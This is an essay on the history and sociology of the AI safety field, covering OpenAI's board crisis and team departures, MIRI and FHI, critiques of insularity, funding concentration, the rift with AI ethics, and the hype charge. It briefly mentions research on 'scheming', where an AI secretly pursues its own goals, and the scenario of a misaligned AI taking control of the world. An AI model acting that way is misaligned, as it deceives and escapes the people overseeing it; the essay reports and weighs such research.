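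OpenAI's safety researchers left in groups at different times. After the departures for Anthropic, the next crisis came in November 2023, when four directors, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four was Helen Toner, who was one of the two analysts who shared a house with Soares in 2015. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, which had paid $30 million for influence through OpenAI's board. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The dispute was not only about safety, and the directors gave few details at the time. But it showed that the board could not use its full legal power over OpenAI against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, the company's main investor.

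In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other parts of the company. In October it also closed a group that had advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for general AI. OpenAI has kept other safety teams, but most of the people whose presence had persuaded Open Philanthropy to trust the company had left.

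Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Four advisers had reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. Two of them, Amodei and Olah, co-founded Anthropic, which Amodei runs. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, and Christiano moved from the Alignment Research Center to the US AI Safety Institute.

MIRI gave up on its main plan at the end of 2020, when it announced that its secret research had largely failed. Its leaders grew steadily more pessimistic. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for an international ban on training the largest models, enforced by military strikes on data centres if necessary. In January 2024 MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky had founded MIRI to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but by 2025 the organisation was trying to prevent it. That year he and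 Soares published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for a worldwide halt.

FHI closed in April 2024 after losing the University of Oxford's support, although for much of its last decade it had plenty of money and many people wanted to work there. By FHI's account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy barred it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg's history describes years of friction between a group that wanted to move quickly and a faculty with slow procedures and other priorities. The faculty has said much less in public, so its side of the dispute is largely missing.

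FHI's AI governance group, which Allan Dafoe had built up, had already left Oxford in 2021 and continues as an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe went to DeepMind, Armstrong co-founded a company, and Evans started a research group in Berkeley, where he still takes on newcomers to the field.

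## Studies by historians, sociologists and critics

People who worked in the early field or funded it have written most of its history. In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed, who had worked mainly on technology in China, and four other researchers at Princeton began to study the field from outside. They published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in *First Monday* in 2024.

### A community that recruits itself

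An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces claims and decides which to believe. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in the 1990s by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. Ahmed and her colleagues asked what these habits are in AI safety, and mostly left aside whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In a summary on the website of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into a single community.

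Ahmed said in a 2024 interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team started with the FTX Future Fund and the people it supported. The team noticed that many of these people came from a few disciplines, such as computer science, mathematics and philosophy, and had read the same few books. For a companion study, the team asked people who worked on alignment what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress.

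Ahmed and her colleagues describe four practices that sustain the community. Members build the community online, through forums such as LessWrong and career advice. 80,000 Hours, for example, judges problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that might help solve them, including jobs at AI companies. Members also forecast when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. They write research papers, and often post their work on forums without peer review so that others can build on it quickly. Finally, donors run prize competitions. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI.

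These practices reinforce one another. A forecast that powerful AI is close makes a career in AI safety look urgent, and the people who then join write papers and forum posts that attract others. In summarizing her view, the makers of another podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe the community as propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

The career histories from around 2016, such as those of Richard Ngo and Neel Nanda, fit this description well. But the urgency also came from outside the field. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, AI researchers in general, most of whom work on other subjects, came to expect powerful machines much sooner.

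Starting with the FTX Future Fund also shaped what the team found. This approach leads to the part of the field closest to effective altruism and may miss academics such as Tom Dietterich, who already had a career in machine learning when he took money from FLI. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what people can say in mainstream computer science. Ahmed is openly sceptical, although she told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest.

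She also recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes "public" from "core" effective altruism. On this view, the movement first attracts people through causes that seem reasonable to outsiders, such as animal welfare, and later introduces them to more contestable ideas about AI. Some recruits may well have experienced it that way, but Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, openly made AI risk a priority in 2016.

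### Three explanations of the growth

Ahmed thinks AI safety would not have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars from sympathetic philanthropies. Burden and colleagues give more weight to ideas and technology. They divide the history into three eras: speculation before 2000, then formal reasoning about ideal agents, and a modern era that began shortly after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In their account, the book and deep learning served as a "rallying cry" for talent and money. Deep learning also gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like, so they could do experiments, whereas earlier work had been largely theoretical.

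David Krueger puts the turning point later. He remembers that neither Bostrom's arguments nor Stuart Russell's reputation persuaded most of his colleagues, and thinks they finally saw that the problems were real because of large language models.

| Explanation | When growth should come | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community and donors (Ahmed) | Once the community exists, and faster when it has money | FLI's grants account for much of the increase in 2016 | The field stayed tiny for years after LessWrong began, and grew after FTX collapsed |
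| *Superintelligence* and deep learning (Burden) | From about 2014 | Spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016 | Most of today's technical staff work at organisations founded since 2021 |
| Language models (Krueger) | From about 2020 | Hinton and Bengio reversed their positions in 2023 | Spending had nearly quadrupled by 2016 |

A community alone was not enough, because LessWrong and the Singularity Summit had existed for years before the field's spending rose sharply. The donors came next, but they were partly responding to the other causes. Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence* some months before he gave FLI $10 million, and Karnofsky changed his mind about technical research partly because transformative AI might resemble the AI of 2016. The money therefore helps explain how the field grew, but it is a weaker explanation for the timing.

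The book's influence is hard to separate from that of deep learning, because it appeared only two years after neural networks began improving rapidly. A philosophy book alone would probably have led to more philosophy, but the best-known papers of June 2016 used the language of machine learning, which suggests that deep learning also shaped the work.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a participant's history of research directions, shows a similar pattern. Its last event for reward modelling, the method behind *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, is in 2017, but publications continue under the name RLHF until 2025. Events for MIRI's agent foundations research decline to a single one in 2024, when MIRI changed course. The number of events depends on what the compiler collected, so it does not measure how much work people did. Papers on both subjects still appear.

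Krueger was explaining what AI researchers believed, not how many worked on safety. The surveys support him in part. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect powerful machines much sooner, but their median estimate of the chance of the worst outcome did not change. Most of the growth in support for safety research came earlier, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. GPT-3, the first language model to impress researchers with its range of abilities, came out in 2020, between those surveys, so they cannot show whether opinion changed before or after its release.

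Most plausibly, the book and deep learning started the growth around 2014, and language models later made it much faster. The community largely determined who was ready to join.

### Insularity and weak peer review

Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics had long been as suspicious of AI safety as they would be of someone recruiting for a religion. Many safety researchers were in turn indifferent to academics. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, or they were busy and nobody wanted to.

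This habit causes problems. Language researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they do not follow the venues where others published them. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. People who already fear rogue AI may make the same mistake, especially when the same small group of authors writes most of the papers.

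The usual defence of bypassing peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, added that most people have seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference begins. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, because reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some delegate their reviews to ChatGPT.

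These are good reasons to post a paper early but weaker reasons never to submit it, since most machine learning researchers post a preprint and then have it reviewed. The argument from speed also applied much less in 2016, when even Karnofsky thought transformative AI was unlikely within 20 years. Some researchers in the field were then trying hard to enter the mainstream. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared at NIPS and *Safely Interruptible Agents* at another established conference, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* remained a preprint.

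Burden and colleagues answer the charge of groupthink better, by describing how researchers challenged the argument of *Superintelligence* after 2014. Paul Christiano doubted that a superintelligence would appear suddenly, because most technologies come after slightly worse versions, especially when many people are trying to build them. Ben Garfinkel questioned whether what is true of most possible goals is also true of the goals engineers would choose. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but aeroplanes do not fly with open windows, because designers choose one of the few arrangements that work.

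Burden and colleagues conclude that the case for existential risk still holds, because each disputed assumption was either unnecessary or still plausible. Christiano himself described how gradual progress could also end in disaster. These exchanges show that people in the field were willing to disagree about basic points. But Christiano and Garfinkel were both insiders who thought the subject worth a career, so their scrutiny could not fully replace review by someone with no stake in the field.

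### Dependence on a few funders

According to the available totals, Coefficient Giving provided 58% of the field's grants in 2024 and perhaps 74% in 2025. Either share would make the opinions of one group of grantmakers hard to ignore. A junior researcher may train in a programme that Coefficient funds, then apply for a job at a non-profit it also funds.

Staff move between these organisations too. Transformer gives the example of METR, whose founder and several researchers came from AI companies. METR has also hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith.

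The likely harm is that researchers stop proposing work they expect the funder to dislike, which would leave almost no evidence. In one suspected case, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes what he considers misguided enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Others think the method is promising in itself, so its popularity does not prove that money distorted anyone's judgment.

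Effective altruists dominate AI safety funding partly because they were early and few others wanted to pay. According to Transformer, federal agencies still have little interest in alignment research. Ahmed told Overthink that the philanthropies had "spun up" money from the National Science Foundation, but Open Philanthropy paid for only a quarter of that programme.

Open Philanthropy has also funded work it doubted, such as MIRI's in 2016. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published most of these criticisms. These examples show some tolerance, but a field with several independent funders would not have to rely on a funder's tolerance.

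### The rift with AI ethics

AI ethics is the usual name for research on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems already in use. One standard example is a hiring program that learns from the CVs of past employees, mostly white men from elite universities, and rejects good candidates with other backgrounds. Another is face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person.

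Krueger dates the start of the rift between AI safety and AI ethics to about 2016. He cites an article that Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, published in the *New York Times* that June, the same month *Concrete Problems* appeared. Under the headline "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", she argued that affluent white men might see a future superintelligence as the biggest threat, but that AI was currently harming people who already faced discrimination.

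Her article contains an early version of what Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The argument is that money, talent and attention are limited, so spending them on speculative catastrophes takes them away from people with real injuries and delays justice for those people until the future risks have been dealt with. Engineers, for their part, complain that when AI ethicists call for "justice" or "inclusivity", it is often unclear what to change in a program.

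Krueger dismisses the distraction argument as zero-sum thinking. The argument was weak as a claim about research money in 2016, because the field's budget was tiny and most of its donors had come to AI through an interest in existential risk. They would probably not have given the money to research on hiring software instead.

The argument is stronger when applied to politicians' attention, because that attention is limited. Ahmed told Overthink that worries about AI-designed bioweapons had taken energy away from more practical regulation. 80,000 Hours used to recommend AI safety partly because it was neglected, and she replies that it no longer is. But in 2016 the White House gave superintelligence almost no weight in policy, so this objection mostly concerns the period after ChatGPT.

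Roytburg and Miller measured the rift by looking at which researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords their papers matched, and studied the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

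One study found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same side, either safety or ethics. If authors had chosen their partners at random, the share would have been about half. The figures for each side alone are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because both sides' totals include the collaborations between them.

These three percentages match exactly if the calculation includes only two kinds of author, but 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. The calculation presumably either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If it left them out, the headline figure describes fewer than half of the authors and omits the people most likely to connect the two groups. Specialists in any subject also tend to write with each other, so 83.1% would be more informative if compared with the same figure for another pair of subjects, such as computer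 vision and machine translation.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore arises because a few prolific authors connect much of any co-author network.

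Another of their tests gives better evidence of a gap, which is real but moderate. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could be linked in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. The data begin in 2020 and exclude preprints, so they cannot show whether the gap opened in 2016.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. They took 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences that started in 2018. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while the safety papers dealt more with anticipating risks from more capable systems. Researchers in both fields worried about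 transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

A conference on fairness will mostly publish papers on fairness, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of sources. This makes the overlap more informative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two sides work together on shared problems and state openly where they disagree. They think this would do more good than attacking each other, refusing to engage, or attending the same conferences without addressing each other's arguments.

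### Was the field really small?

How the field became established depends on what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophes.

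Many safety researchers would accept the rule if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they do not follow it in practice. They distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides their decisions. *Concrete Problems*, for example, defines accidents in a way that could easily cover a hiring program that rejects women, but Amodei and colleagues set fairness aside.

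The boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with, and which experts governments invite to advise them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every attempt to reduce harm on its merits, and want researchers who study social harms to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

Under their rule, the field in 2016 would have included engineers who were trying to prove that self-driving cars were safe, researchers who studied how to fool neural networks with altered images, and the people who had been holding workshops on fairness in machine learning since 2014. Nobody has counted them, but there were surely far more than the dozen or so who met Farquhar's narrower rule.

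His count is still useful, because a total for all research on AI harms would have hidden how few people worked on existential risk. The broad rule is also hard to apply because it depends on a project's aim, and someone who makes face recognition more accurate for people with dark skin may want to prevent wrongful arrests, sell a better product or both.

### Is extinction risk company hype?

Some critics regard talk of extinction as advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Ahmed told Overthink that the release of ChatGPT was a marketing stunt. She also cited Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the AI companies, who thinks that even people who want to stop AI add to the hype by insisting on how powerful it is. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for a related tactic, in which a company's leaders warn of a catastrophe, present themselves as the responsible developers,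 and conclude that they must build the technology before someone worse does.

Krueger replies that AI safety existed before Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The dates support him, since Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000, a decade before DeepMind and fifteen years before OpenAI. The basic worry is older still. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance closer. Company scientists such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun were also among the best-known sceptics of this worry in 2015.

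So the companies did not invent the fear, though they may still exploit it. The fear also helped create some of these companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that the writings behind today's "doomer" views also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This suggests that fear is not always good for business, since a company that wanted to sell its products through fear would presumably approve claims about the downsides more readily. But this is one anonymous person's account of how OpenAI reviewed research, and the company's leaders may speak differently in public.

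### Mistakes that researchers admit

People inside the field have made some of the same criticisms. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 safety researchers, including Krueger, Ngo and Daniel Filan, whether the community had made any big mistakes. Their answers differed, but common ones were that it had relied too much on theory, been too insular, thought too little for itself, and put people off with strange or extreme views. Some said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies. Others regretted that it had ignored policy, or that it had called for an unhelpful pause in AI development.

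The record of 2016 partly supports these complaints. MIRI did mostly theoretical work, and Open Philanthropy became a major donor to OpenAI the following year. The complaint about policy is less accurate. Farquhar estimated that almost a quarter of the field's spending in 2016 went to AI strategy, although much of that research had little direct connection to practical politics.

The 17 researchers were more divided than their reputation suggests. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may have agreed with either group, because not every interview covered the same topics. All 17 already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Many criticised MIRI, but the interviews do not include its view because nobody from MIRI was available.

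Another possible mistake, according to Transformer, is that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. Around 2016, the lack of such a coalition was partly deliberate, because both FLI and Karnofsky were wary of press coverage.
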